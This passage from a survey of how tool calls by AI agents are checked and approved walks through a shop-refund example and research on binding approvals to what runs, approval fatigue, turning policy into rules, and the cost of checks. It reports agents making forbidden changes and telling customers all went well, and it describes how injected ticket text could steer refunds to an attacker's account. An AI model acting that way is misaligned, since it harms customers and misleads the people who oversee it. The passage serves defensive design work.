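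If such small changes are common, the supervisor could approve "up to 260 dollars". The record would contain a limit, and the PEP would check that the amount does not exceed it. This avoids a second request, but only if the screen clearly presents the figure as a limit.

The fourth condition covers changes outside the call, such as a colleague refunding the rug by hand at 10:10. The digest would still match at 10:13, but the approval would be stale, like the stored path check in the redirected-link experiment. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) therefore recommends rechecking the authority, the policy and the scope immediately before the call takes effect.

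Other recent designs use similar rules. In *LEANGUARD* (2026), a confirmation cannot cover different arguments or a second execution, and in *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026), an approval becomes void if the target, value or state changes. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) explain in *Approve What, Exactly?* that European payment rules already tie a payer's approval to the amount and the payee. Of the eight agent approval mechanisms whose binding they could measure, three bound the approval fully to what ran, one did so partly and four did not.

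### Using an approval only once

Single use is hard to enforce because two copies of the dispatcher might both read `uses_left: 1` and both send the refund. To prevent this, Majid's design separates approval from sending. Once the policy allows the request and the supervisor approves it, the system creates a right to send that exact request at most once. Just before sending, the system rechecks the authority and the approval and permanently marks the right as used. Only the process that completes this step may contact the payment service.

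A connection may then fail after the request is sent. The payment service might still have issued the refund, so Majid doesn't take a timeout as evidence that nothing happened. Majid records the outcome as unknown, blocks conflicting work, and determines what happened only from evidence such as the payment service's records.

Because the program uses up the right to issue the refund before sending the request, a crash between the two steps leaves Ana without a refund until someone investigates. Majid accepts that risk to avoid paying twice. The guarantee covers only the shop's side. A payment service could still process a single request twice, which an idempotency key helps prevent. Majid has published the design and a proposed set of 13 tests, but no implementation or measurements.

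### When an approved script reads other files

A call can match the approved arguments exactly and still do something the supervisor did not approve. Suppose the supervisor approves `process_refunds.py`, a script that issues a batch of refunds and reads the maximum refund amount from `limits.json`. If somebody later raises that maximum, the digest still matches because the script and the command that starts it have not changed, but the script can now issue larger refunds.

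Hossen (2026), in *When the Approved File Is Unchanged*, measured how often this kind of change occurs in 20 public code repositories. Each had a file that someone might approve, such as a deployment script, and other files that it would read when run. Of 5,251 commits, 542 altered at least one of these files, and in 296 of those (54.6%) the approved file stayed the same. All 296 were ordinary development work, not attacks.

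The percentage is less certain than a sample of 296 commits would suggest, because 130 of them come from one repository. Without that repository, the share falls to 43.6%. Resampling the repositories gives a 95% interval from 35.6% to 70.6%. Hossen also selected cases in which the approved file depends on others, so the figure does not apply to self-contained scripts. Still, checking only one file at approval would miss a large part of the relevant changes in repositories like these.

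Hossen defines a task's authority set, $A$, as the set of files that the task's configuration leads it to read. An approval covering a set of files $S$ is sound if $S \supseteq A$, meaning that it includes every file in the authority set. Hossen calls this property authority-set integrity. The approval is exact if $S = A$, so that unrelated changes do not cancel it.

The simplest sound choice is to approve a snapshot of the whole repository and run exactly that snapshot. This works well for a single deployment, but any edit, even to the documentation, would end a standing approval. An approval that covered only the authority set would have needed renewal at 542 of the 5,251 commits, about one in ten, compared with 246 for an approval that covered only the main file.

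Someone also has to decide which files an approval covers. Hossen asked two coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, to produce approval records that could cover a set of files. In 59 of 62 records, the set included every relevant file in the workspace. But for one cloud deployment, 16 runs produced five different sets, and two of the resulting records omitted all 42 files that defined what the deployment would create. Both records had correct digests, so a system that checked only digests would have accepted them.

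Hossen therefore recommends that the approval system compute the digest itself and get the list from a source it can verify, such as the deployment tool's record of its inputs or a reviewed list in the repository. The agent's list can serve as a proposal. The method covers only files in the repository, so the shop needs separate controls for downloaded packages and outside services.

### How people answer approval prompts

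A perfect record shows what the supervisor approved, but not whether the supervisor read it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the coding tool Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, which gives reason to doubt that they read each one. Most of those prompts probably concern harmless commands, so the rate alone doesn't establish carelessness. The same users reject 39% of the plans the tool presents, which suggests that they engage with some requests, although they may reject plans for their quality rather than their safety.

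A controlled test gives stronger evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research company and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had less to lose in the study's test environment than on their own projects. Anthropic published the results to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in the comparison.

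People who face many prompts stop paying close attention, a decline usually called approval fatigue. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that repeated approval may reflect habit or a need to keep working rather than growing trust. Many users eventually turn the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of file damage by agents and found that user review was a factor in 105. Automatic approval contributed to 80 reports and uninformative prompts to 31. These reports come only from people who noticed damage and wrote about it, so they cannot show how often such damage occurs in ordinary use.

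Users who write their own rules can still approve actions that go beyond the task if most of those rules require the agent to ask first. In the user study *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), only 26 of 140 user-written rules settled a decision in advance. Agents working under these rules carried out 148 actions that went beyond the task, and users had approved 133 of them when prompted.

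What the prompt contains also matters. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of which broke a restriction that the user had set. Each volunteer used one of four screens:

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
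| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Arguments, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Matching the executed call to the approved one requires the exact arguments, but people in this study who saw them still approved more than two-fifths of the unsafe requests. Many of those requests looked harmless on their own and broke the restriction only because of an earlier step, such as the email to Ana that contained Ben's address. Most of the improvement came from adding information. The further gain from organising it is uncertain, because the adjusted difference between the last two screens was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval that includes zero. Half of the requests were unsafe, a far higher share than a supervisor would normally see, so real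 reviewers may be less alert.

The shop's code can check the rug's price, the account's owner and any earlier refunds before it involves a person. The supervisor's screen could then show that Ana would receive 240 dollars for a rug that the courier's records list as delivered, with links to the order and the delivery record. A person has to decide whether to believe Ana, and a supervisor who receives only a few such questions a day is more likely to think about each one.

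## Who writes the policy, and when a model judges

Every check so far assumes that someone has turned the shop's policy into rules. The shop's handbook might say, "We refund items that arrive damaged if the customer tells us within 30 days." An employee can apply this sentence to Ana's lamp without much thought. A PDP cannot evaluate it until someone has settled what each part means:

| Words in the policy | What someone has to specify | Where the answer comes from |
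|---|---|---|
| "We refund" | The amount (with or without delivery, less earlier refunds) and the account | Order and payment records |
| "items" | Whether sale goods and gifts count | A decision by the merchant |
| "arrive damaged" | What counts as damage, and how much evidence is enough | The ticket and any photographs |
| "the customer" | Whether the person writing placed the order | Login and order records |
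| "tells us" | Whether the date of the ticket or of the refund matters | Ticket records |
| "within 30 days" | Whether the count starts at purchase or delivery | Delivery records |

After these decisions, most of the sentence becomes a rule that code can check:

```text
allow issue_refund(order, amount, account) if
    order.customer == ticket.customer
    account == order.payment_account
    0 < amount <= order.price_paid - order.already_refunded
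    ticket.opened_at <= order.delivered_at + 30 days
    damage_accepted(ticket, order)
```

Every condition except the last compares the call with the shop's records. The last, `damage_accepted`, stands for a decision that a person or a model still has to make. The rule covers only damaged items, so the shop needs another rule for lost parcels such as Ana's rug.

The shop's staff can write such rules by hand, as ScopeGate requires. A model can also derive them from the handbook, or generate a new set of permissions for each task.

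### Translating a policy document

Chen, Kang and Li (2025), in *ShieldAgent*, use GPT-4o to extract individual policies from long documents. Each extracted policy includes definitions of its terms, its scope, the constraint itself and a reference to the source. The model then turns the policy into logical rules, splits vague or compound rules into ones with clear yes-or-no conditions, and merges duplicates. Experts can review the result. For a passage in GitLab's handbook about confidential data, one extracted rule is:

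```text
(is_confidential_data AND NOT user_authorized) IMPLIES NOT delete_data
```

The passage also prohibits unauthorized access, modification and sharing, so other rules have to cover those.

While an agent works, ShieldAgent uses models and other tools to decide whether each condition is true. It then combines the rules using learned weights, because some extracted rules are wrong and treating them all as absolute would block too many safe actions. In tests on web agents, it identified 90.1% of the violated rules and wrongly flagged 4.8% of safe runs. The weights are a reasonable response to unreliable rules, but they can let an action pass even though it breaks a low-weight rule, which the shop would not want for its rule against paying strangers.

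Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, measured how often extracted rules are defective. In their system, a model proposes the rules, ordinary code checks them against the tools' definitions, and the rules that pass run without a model. The code repaired or rejected 37% of the proposed rules for an airline and 13% for a retailer. One rule turned "authenticate the user before any action" into a block on every tool, including the two that authenticate users, so no user could have been authenticated. Other rules required the user's confirmation for eight tools that only read data. A larger model also proposed rules that referred to arguments their tools did not have.

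With the checked rules in place, the share of data-changing calls that broke the airline's policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6%, although the agent made only about a third as many data-changing calls. On the retail tasks, the share fell from 30.8% to 6.9%.

A rule can pass these checks and still misstate the policy. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) defines a correct translation as one that gives the same decisions as the original text in every situation the agent could reach. Nobody can check this directly, because the text is ambiguous. Palumbo and colleagues therefore check more narrowly whether every requirement in the document has a rule and whether every rule has a requirement behind it. For the second check, a model describes what a rule does without seeing the original text, and the system compares that description with the source. If the handbook counted 30 days from delivery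 but the shop's rule counted them from purchase, the description would probably reveal the mistake.

A translation should also show which parts of the policy it leaves out. *VIGIL* (2026), which also translates written policies, prompts the model to return "Unsupported" when it cannot express a requirement using the available actions and conditions. For "arrive damaged", that would be better than inventing a test, such as whether the ticket contains the word "broken".

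Covering more of a policy can make an agent less useful. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, translated an 88-rule hospital policy into Cedar. Earlier researchers had coded only 23 of those rules by hand. When Mondl and colleagues replayed recordings of ordinary medical tasks against the Cedar rules, the rules blocked 253 of the 259 runs in which the agent tried to change a record. They present the block rate as evidence of broad coverage, but it could equally mean that the rules were too strict for the work. Two of the most active rules required the agent to restate the patient's details and to get confirmation before a change. The benchmark has no safety policy, so the recorded agents probably had little reason to do either. The test did not measure whether an agent could still complete its tasks under these rules.

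### Permissions for a single task

A handbook covers every ticket, so its rules usually permit more than any one ticket needs. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, have a model write a narrower policy from the user's request and the list of tools. The policy specifies which tools the agent may call and with what arguments, and Progent blocks everything else. After a tool returns new information, the model can propose an updated policy. If $A(P)$ is the set of calls that policy $P$ allows, Progent accepts the update $P'$ automatically only when:

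$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

Z3, the solver that Agent-C also uses, determines whether this holds. An update that would allow any new call needs approval, so injected text cannot silently add a tool. It may still be able to choose a value that the first policy left open. Suppose an employee asks the agent to refund the lamp on order 4471 without naming an account:

| Event | Accounts the policy allows | Progent's response |
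|---|---|---|
| The model writes the first policy | Any | Accepts it |
| The agent reads the order, and the model limits refunds to its account | `acct_2047` | Accepts the narrower policy |
| The agent reads the ticket, and injected text leads the model to add an account | `acct_2047` and `acct_8812` | Asks for approval |

If the agent had read the ticket before the order, injected text could have led the model to limit refunds to `acct_8812`. Under Progent's definition, this also narrows the policy, so it needs no approval. Adding Ana's real account would then require approval. The shop can prevent this by having its own code set the account from the order records before the agent starts.

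Yu and colleagues found a related weakness when they ran Progent on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Of the 16 attacks that succeeded, 12 involved requests to pay a bill and four involved refunds. None of the users' requests included the recipient's account number, so a policy written from the request could not restrict which account was paid. NOMOS blocked payments to the attackers' accounts because its fixed rule allowed payments only to recipients the user had named or paid before. But in one task the rule also blocked the genuine payment, because the correct account number appeared only in the bill.

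Progent does much better in its developers' own tests. Across AgentDojo, it cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, even though the test setup approved every request to widen the policy. With the first policy and no updates, the rate was 2.5%. The rate fell to zero when a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, but the researchers assumed a careful reviewer who would never allow unrestricted payments. Only 6% of updates needed approval.

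Operators can add fixed rules that apply to every task. A call that these rules forbid stays forbidden whatever the model writes, but a call they explicitly allow is not checked against the task's own policy. The shop should therefore use fixed rules mainly for prohibitions, such as a ban on changing the payout account.

### The circularity argument

Mellafe Zuvic rejects every method that lets a model write rules, because one injection could corrupt both the call and the rule. The ban applies before deployment as well as during a session, and it includes limits and lists of permitted accounts that come even indirectly from a model. A model may also have a backdoor, a hidden behaviour planted during training, so it could write a bad rule without reading any injected text.

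ActGov, from Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ActGov*, uses models both to draft rules and to help apply them. Before deployment, a model proposes rules based on tool descriptions, ordinary tasks and recorded attacks. A solver then looks for any combination of facts $r$ and decision $v$ that the rules would permit but a required safety property would not:

$$\exists r, v:\; \text{Domain}(r) \wedge P(r,v) \wedge \neg A(r,v)$$

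Here $\text{Domain}(r)$ means $r$ is a possible combination of facts, $P$ is the rules, and $A$ is the safety property. If the solver finds such a case, the model must revise the rules. Administrators review the final rules, which then stay fixed.

During a task, ordinary code supplies most of the facts, such as whether a tool sends data outside the company. A separate model supplies a few that require reading, choosing each answer from a fixed list. For the origin of an account number, the choices include "named by the user", "untrusted injected content" and "unknown". Fixed rules then make the decision. These rules never process the text of a ticket, so a request for an exception written there has no effect on them.

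The separate model still has to interpret text that an outsider may have written. If it wrongly labels `acct_8812` as an account the employee named, the solver will apply the rules correctly but may still allow the refund, because it doesn't check whether the labels are true. Sometimes the shop can use ordinary code instead of the model. For example, code can check whether the employee named an account by searching for the number in the employee's request.

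| | ScopeGate | Progent | ActGov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has to trust | The staff who write the rules, and the shop's records | A model's reading of the request, and whoever approves wider permissions | The reviewed rules, and a model's labels |
| Suits tasks where | The shop knows the permitted values in advance | The request itself sets the limits | The work resembles the examples behind the rules |
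| Errors enter through | Missing or outdated rules | Values the request leaves open, and careless approvals | Wrong labels, and unfamiliar tasks |

Two research groups have compared Progent with their own systems. Yu and colleagues obtained the banking results below with the model Gemma 4 26B, and Zhang and colleagues obtained the others with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. AgentDyn is a benchmark in which an agent often has to look in outside content to find the right target for an action.

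| Test | Defence | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, banking only | None | 46.5% | 79.2% |
| | Progent | 5.6% | 62.5% |
| | NOMOS | 0% | 70.8% |
| AgentDojo | None | 6.1% | 87.8% |
| | Progent | 0.8% | 81.6% |
| | ActGov | 0% | 75.5% |
| AgentDyn | None | 8.6% | 76.7% |
| | Progent | 1.4% | 21.7% |
| | ActGov | 0.7% | 60.0% |

Both groups had an interest in the outcome, but the pattern makes sense. Progent completed more tasks than ActGov on AgentDojo, where the user's request often contains enough information to set the limits, but did far worse on AgentDyn, where it often doesn't. Support tickets are like AgentDyn here, because the agent usually has to read the ticket to learn what the customer wants.

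ActGov's results depend heavily on the examples used to build its rules. With rules built from AgentDojo, it stopped every attack on AgentDyn, but the agent completed only 10.0% of ordinary tasks, compared with 60.0% under rules built from AgentDyn. Even the 60.0% may be optimistic, because Zhang and colleagues split task-attack pairs between building and testing the rules, so the same task could appear on both sides with a different attack. The shop would need a good collection of its own tickets to build its rules from.

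The circularity argument is strongest when a model writes or changes rules after reading a ticket. It is weaker when a model drafts rules from the shop's own handbook, because a customer who writes a ticket can't influence that text. The draft may still be wrong, as Yu and colleagues found, and the concern about backdoors remains. But the shop can check a draft before using it, and rules written by people need checking too. A complete ban on model-written drafts therefore seems too strict, as long as someone who understands refunds reads the actual rules and not just the model's summary. Drafts based on recorded attacks or on descriptions from outside MCP servers need more care, since outsiders wrote some of that text.

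### A learned judge with a threshold

ActGov's model only labels facts. *Think Before You Act* (October 2026) gives a model a larger role. Its system, JevAct, uses a decision model called Kev to check calls that change data. Kev returns a probability for each possible answer to a fixed question instead of generating text.

Before deployment, Claude Opus 4.6 turns the written policy into yes-or-no questions, a logical rule that combines the answers, and code for anything that requires calculation. In the airline test, the policy allows a cancellation if the customer booked within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, the ticket is business class, or insurance covers the reason. Code calculates the hours since booking from the records. Kev answers questions about the conversation, such as whether the customer confirmed the cancellation.

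JevAct flags a call if the code finds a violation or the answers do not satisfy the rule. If $p_i$ is the probability that the answer to question $i$ is yes, $V$ the set of violations that the code finds and $B$ the rule, then:

$$\text{flag} \iff V \neq \varnothing \;\lor\; \neg B(a_1, \ldots, a_n), \qquad a_i = \begin{cases} \text{no} & \text{if } p_i \le 0.05 \\ \text{yes} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

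This threshold is lenient toward the agent. If the shop asked whether the ticket described damage and Kev put the probability at 10%, the answer would count as yes. The shop could instead require at least 95% for refunds, but it would then hold more genuine claims.

When a call is flagged, the agent receives an explanation and can revise the call. Once it has used both revisions, the next call runs without another check. JevAct therefore helps the agent work carefully but is not an enforcement point in the sense used here. To make it one, the shop would have to hold the final call for a person to review.

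In a test on 260 labelled airline calls, Kev made very few false denials and many false approvals:

| | Kev flagged | Kev let through |
|---|---|---|
| 101 incorrect calls | 32 | 69 |
| 159 correct calls | 2 | 157 |

These figures cover Kev's answers without the code. Forty-two of the incorrect calls violated nothing the questions checked, so even a perfect judge would have passed them. The questions covered the airline's policy, not the customer's request. The smaller Kev-9B did much worse on long inputs. Above about 8,000 tokens, it caught two of 32 incorrect calls, while the standard version caught 11. Long support threads could cause the same problem.

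Code did much of the useful work. In a single run of the airline tasks with GPT-4.1, the agent's success rate was:

| Checks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 50.0% |
| Kev's questions only | 57.1% |
| Code only | 68.0% |
| Both | 72.0% |
| Flag every data-changing call once, without checking it | 50.0% |

The last row suggests that GPT-4.1 benefited from the content of the checks and not just from a second attempt. For another agent model, gpt-oss-120b, flagging calls at random helped as much as the full system. The number of airline tasks that succeeded in all three runs rose for four of six agent models and fell for the other two. All eight models tested on telecom support improved, but that gain disappeared when a different model played the customer.

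None of these tests included injected instructions. Kev reads the conversation, including the customer's messages, so an outsider can try to influence its answers.

### Dividing the questions

*Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) recommends using models only for decisions that are hard to express in code, and limiting both what those models can read and what they can decide. Checks on amounts, recipients, deadlines and the order of steps rarely need a model, because the answers are in records or in the call itself. Purpose and relevance are harder to check in code, because no field in the order records shows whether a customer is describing damage or whether a paragraph in a reply relates to the question.

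*Sapien* (2026) has a policy language that combines the two. An author writes formal rules about call order and arguments, and can add a condition in ordinary language for a separate model to evaluate. A reviewer can then find every place where a decision depends on a model. In the shop's refund rule, only `damage_accepted` would need such a condition.

The other conditions also limit the harm from a wrong answer. If a customer persuades the model that an intact lamp is broken, they can get at most one refund of the lamp's price, to the account that paid for it. A model that judged the whole refund could also be wrong about the amount or the account. For expensive items, the model could sort the tickets and leave the decision to a supervisor.

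### Testing and changing the rules

Yu and colleagues test new rules by replaying them over recorded conversations. In one early trial, a rule that passed every structural check refused 95.9% of a tool's calls in conversations where the agent had completed the task correctly. Their system raises an alarm only when the refusal rate reaches 90%, so it would miss a rule that wrongly refused half of all genuine refunds. The shop should read a sample of the refusals, including those from rules that rarely block anything.

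Replays can also mislead. JevAct drops any question that flags more than 10% of a tool's recorded calls, on the assumption that real violations are rare. Yet the unprotected airline agent that Yu and colleagues tested broke the policy in most of its data-changing calls. With an agent like that, the filter could remove the questions that detect its most common mistakes, so someone should check whether the flagged calls were correct before a question is dropped.

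JevAct has another safeguard that is easier to recommend. The model that wrote the checking code reviews a sample of the calls the code flagged and fixes any errors it finds. On airline tasks set aside for testing, this reduced false alarms from 11.3% to 1.4% of correct calls.

Rules also have to change when the policy does. Mondl and colleagues label each Cedar rule with the passage it came from, so an editor who changes that passage can find the rules that depend on it. ActGov reruns its solver on every revised rule set before deployment. The shop could also number each version of its rules and record that number with every decision, so staff could later work out why the PDP allowed a particular refund. If the shop shortens its deadline from 30 days to 14, it has to specify which version applies to Ana, who bought her lamp before the change.

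## What enforcement costs and when it helps

However carefully the shop tests its rules, they will sometimes block a call it wanted, and every check takes time. In some of the information-flow systems described earlier, agents completed about half as many tasks with the policy checks on. But if a forbidden call would itself ruin the task, blocking it can raise the success rate.

### When a blocked call saves the task

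Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested this on the 50 airline tasks of τ²-bench. The agent receives the airline's policy in writing, but the tools do not enforce it. For example, the cancellation tool cancels any booking that exists, even if the policy forbids it. The benchmark compares the final database with the correct one, so a forbidden cancellation makes the run fail. No tool reports an error, and the agent may tell the customer that everything went well. With GPT-4o mini as the agent, 78% of failures were silent in this way.

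The researchers added four gates. Each is a short function that reads the database before a call changes it, then either allows the call or rejects it with a reason. They later audited the gates, counting a rejection as correct if the benchmark's reference solution avoids that call.

| Gate | What it rejects | Calls blocked | Correct blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | Cancelling a booking that the policy protects | 161 | 161 |
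| Reading first | Changing a record the agent has not read in this session | 90 | 70 |
| Baggage | Charging wrongly for bags, or removing them against the policy | 42 | 2 |
| Passenger count | Changing the number of passengers | 9 | 9 |

With the gates, the success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0% over 250 runs, and a repetition with 750 new runs showed almost the same gain (30.8% to 43.1%). Blocking a cancellation leaves the database unchanged, so the agent can still find a permitted solution. The block alone may be enough when the right outcome is to change nothing. In one task, where the customer lies to get a cancellation, agents passed all 16 runs with the gates and at most one in 16 without them.

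Most of the improvement came from the 26 tasks in which a gate blocked something, where success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24 tasks, the rise was smaller and could be due to chance. The agents also became more consistent. With the gates, GPT-4o mini solved 26% of the tasks in all five runs, up from 8% without them. A stronger model, GPT-5.2, improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the researchers did not repeat that test, and the 95% interval for the gain goes as low as 0.4 percentage points.

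Reddy and colleagues credit the cancellation gate with nearly all of the gain. The gate's perfect record supports this, but removing it from a larger set of five gates lowered success by only two points, so its exact share of the gain is uncertain. Removing any one of the other four raised success by three to six points. Adding rules therefore doesn't always help, especially when a rule is as inaccurate as the baggage gate. The researchers tested the gates on the same tasks throughout and did not try stating the rules more forcefully in the prompt.

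The gates did not help in τ²-bench's retail tasks, where the tools already refuse many forbidden calls. Success on eight retail tasks fell from 62.5% to 57.8%, a difference that could be chance. The researchers attribute most of it to a bug that blocked corrected calls the tools would have accepted. If the shop's payment service already refuses a second refund for the same order, repeating that rule in the agent adds little protection and creates another place for mistakes. A rule against paying `acct_8812` is much more useful, because the payment service would otherwise send the money.

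Yu and colleagues found a similar contrast with their NOMOS rules. The success rate rose from 39.2% to 47.6% on airline tasks and fell from 52.4% to 50.2% on retail tasks. Neither change is statistically significant for single runs, but the airline gain is significant when a task must succeed two, three or four times in a row.

Enforcement can also have a benefit that ordinary success rates don't show. In 52 of the 239 retail runs that passed without the NOMOS rules, the agent had broken the policy. When only runs that passed without a violation are counted, the rules raised retail success from 41.0% to 47.8%. However, in most of these violations, the agent made a second change without asking the customer to confirm again. If one confirmation may cover several changes, the gain shrinks to 0.7 points, which could be chance.

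### A proved check and explained denials

LeanGuard, the system in *LEANGUARD*, adds a mathematical proof that its checker works as specified. Its policies are programs in Lean 4, a language in which a computer can also verify proofs. When the model proposes a call, a program called an adapter collects the relevant facts from the database and from a record of earlier events. Text in a tool's output does not count as evidence, so an injected note claiming that the customer agreed has no effect. LeanGuard then applies this rule:

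$$\text{allow} \iff \bigvee_{p} p(c) \;\wedge\; \bigwedge_{r} r(c) \;\wedge\; \bigwedge_{f} \neg f(c) \;\wedge\; \text{no error}$$

Here $c$ is the call along with the facts and the history. At least one permit $p$ must cover the call, every applicable requirement $r$ must hold, and no prohibition $f$ may apply. A requirement might be, for example, that the order belongs to the customer. If a fact is missing or malformed, LeanGuard denies the call.

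For τ²-bench, the researchers wrote 45 rules covering 43 retail, airline and telecom tools. They ran 278 tasks with each of five Qwen models, which range from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. Without LeanGuard, the agents made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed data, in 28 of 1,390 runs. The true number is probably higher, because a later replay cannot establish whether a customer had agreed to a change. With LeanGuard, no forbidden call ran. That result follows from the design, since LeanGuard's own rules define which calls are forbidden. The effect on the agents' work is more informative:

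| | No check | Bare denial | Explained denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Calls stopped | None | 983 | 719 |
| Denied actions later completed properly | None | 34 of 620 | 48 of 526 |

Bare denials, which report only that the call did not run, lowered task success by a significant 3.8 points (p = 0.007). Explained denials also name the broken rule and give a hint, such as asking the customer to confirm an exchange. They lowered task success by 1.8 points, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.21). Agents recovered from explained denials more often than from bare ones (p = 0.02), but the two-point difference in task success was not significant (p = 0.13).

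All of the loss came from retail, where success fell from 73.9% to 66.0% with explained denials. Airline and telecom success each rose by about 2.5 points. This agrees with the contrast Reddy and colleagues found, although one of LeanGuard's retail rules was also stricter than the benchmark's policy and contributed to 158 denials.

Lean can also search for a corrected call and prove that the policy would allow it. The researchers tried this afterwards on 252 denials caused by argument values, and the search found a permitted correction for 88, in a median of 2 milliseconds. In 64 of those 88 cases, the correction sent a refund to the order's original payment method. For the shop, this would mean replacing `acct_8812` with `acct_2047`.

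No agent received these corrections during a task, so their effect on success is unknown. Agents completed the task in 16 of the 22 cases where they made the same correction themselves, and in 7 of the 66 cases where they did not. This may be because agents that can find the correction are better at the task. A permitted correction may also be unsuitable, for instance if `acct_2047` belongs to a card that no longer works.

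### What the proof covers

The Lean proof establishes that every call LeanGuard allows satisfies the formal policy, whatever the history. The computer checks the proof when it builds the policy, so the proof adds no time to individual calls. But the proof does not establish that the formal policy matches the written one. A model helped draft the rules, and people corrected them. The rules cover only requirements that a check on tool calls can enforce. If the shop wrote 300 dollars where it meant 30, LeanGuard would allow the larger refund.

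The guarantee also assumes that every important call passes through LeanGuard and that the adapter reports the database correctly. The proof also does not cover records of the customer's consent. In the experiments, a separate model stood in for a trusted confirmation screen and sometimes made mistakes, such as recording an approval without the payment limit the user had set.

A correct checker can still block most of an agent's ordinary work if the policy grants too few permissions. On DTap, a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks, LeanGuard cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%. It also cut the completion rate for ordinary tasks from 53.1% to 12.5%, because the policy used in the test let agents read data but not change it. In telecom, where ordinary tasks rarely require changes, their completion rate stayed at about 75% while the success rate of direct attacks fell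 from 55.1% to 2.4%. The attacks that still succeeded across the benchmark worked through the agent's written replies, which LeanGuard does not check.

### How long a check takes

Checking a rule inside the agent's process takes almost no time. Yu and colleagues measured an average of 3 microseconds per decision over 1,801 replayed calls, close to the 2.6 microseconds of the delegation broker described earlier. Tallam also measured single-digit microseconds, and recommends keeping the PDP beside the agent to avoid network delays. Larger inputs take longer. In *Keep the Process, Change the Supplier* (2026), the median time for a call rose from 0.2 to 5.5 milliseconds as a transaction grew from two ledger lines to 256.

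Rules enforced in the operating system also add little overhead. *ActPlane* (2026) reports slowdowns of 1.9% when replaying 68 agent actions and 6.5% when compiling the Linux kernel, both with 32 rules loaded. No rule matched during these runs, so the figures exclude the time spent responding to a violation. Solvers are slower than simple rules, and the one in *VIGIL* took 0.27 seconds.

A separate gateway adds a trip over the network. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) reports a median of 8.3 milliseconds over 1,000 consecutive calls on a local deployment, with 99% of calls taking at most 23.1 milliseconds. The Aegis gateway extracts all the text from a call's arguments, compares it with 22 patterns of dangerous content and then applies the policy. A gateway in another data centre would take longer to reach.

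*Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan et al., 2026) reports measurements under heavier traffic for PayPal's gateway, which runs on the open-source proxy Envoy. At about 2,260 requests per second, the median overhead was 4 milliseconds and the 99th percentile was 11 milliseconds. This gateway controls access to models, while a separate PayPal system controls tools. The test used two small server instances, a simulated model service and one shared credential. It covered identifying the caller, selecting the model, fetching credentials and rewriting the request, but not processing responses. Company policies could add to the overhead, and the test did not approach the gateway's maximum load.

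Model judges take far longer than rules. In *Agent-Sentry* (2026), judge calls took an average of 1.2 seconds each on two high-end graphics processors. Yu and colleagues compared their rules with a judge that read the whole conversation before every change. Conversations averaged 21.3 seconds with the rules and 37.1 seconds with the judge, with no significant difference in task success.

A smaller or specialised judge can save time but may block more. *Jev-Guard* (2026) reports that its specialised judge took 1.33 seconds of review per ordinary task, compared with 4.80 seconds for a general model. Agents completed 51 of 64 ordinary tasks with the specialised judge and 57 with the general one.

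These delays add up over a task with 20 tool calls:

| Check | Typical time per call | Over 20 calls |
|---|---|---|
| Rule in the agent's process (Yu and colleagues) | 3 microseconds | 0.06 milliseconds |
| Local gateway with text scanning (Yuan and colleagues) | 8.3 milliseconds | 0.17 seconds |
| Rules first, then a judge for 3.1% of calls (*Agent-Sentry*) | 0.04 seconds on average | 0.7 seconds |
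| Judge for every call (*Agent-Sentry*) | 1.2 seconds | 24 seconds |

A model usually needs a second or more to produce each call, so a user would hardly notice the first two delays. Writing a new policy for each task can take longer than all the checks combined. In *Sapien*, a model writes the policy before the agent starts, which took 43 to 100 seconds per AgentDojo task, depending on the model. Each rule check took less than a millisecond.

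Surapani and colleagues warn that saving time by skipping checks on minor calls, checking calls in batches or reusing earlier decisions leaves gaps an attacker can exploit. Developers can avoid these gaps by running the full rules on every call and reserving slow checks for unclear cases, provided that an outsider's text cannot influence which calls count as unclear.

### How wrongful denials add up

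Even a low rate of false alarms can matter. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in its developers' own collection, but wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). All six were database queries containing the word OR, which also appears in a common form of SQL injection, so a search for order 4471 or order 4502 could trigger an alarm. The refund to `acct_8812` probably would not, because an account number contains no suspicious text.

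Suppose each legitimate call has a 1% chance of a wrongful denial, and a task needs 20 calls. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful denial is:

$$1-(1-0.01)^{20}\approx 0.18$$

If the rules wrongly deny 1% of legitimate calls, and these errors are independent, about 18% of tasks with 20 such calls would run into a wrongful denial. To keep that figure below 5%, the rate per call would have to be under about 0.26%. Confirming this with 95% confidence would take roughly 1,200 randomly chosen legitimate calls without a single wrongful denial.

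A denial does not always end the task. If the agent recovers from a share $s$ of wrongful denials, the chance of losing the task is:

$$1-\big(1-0.01(1-s)\big)^{20}$$

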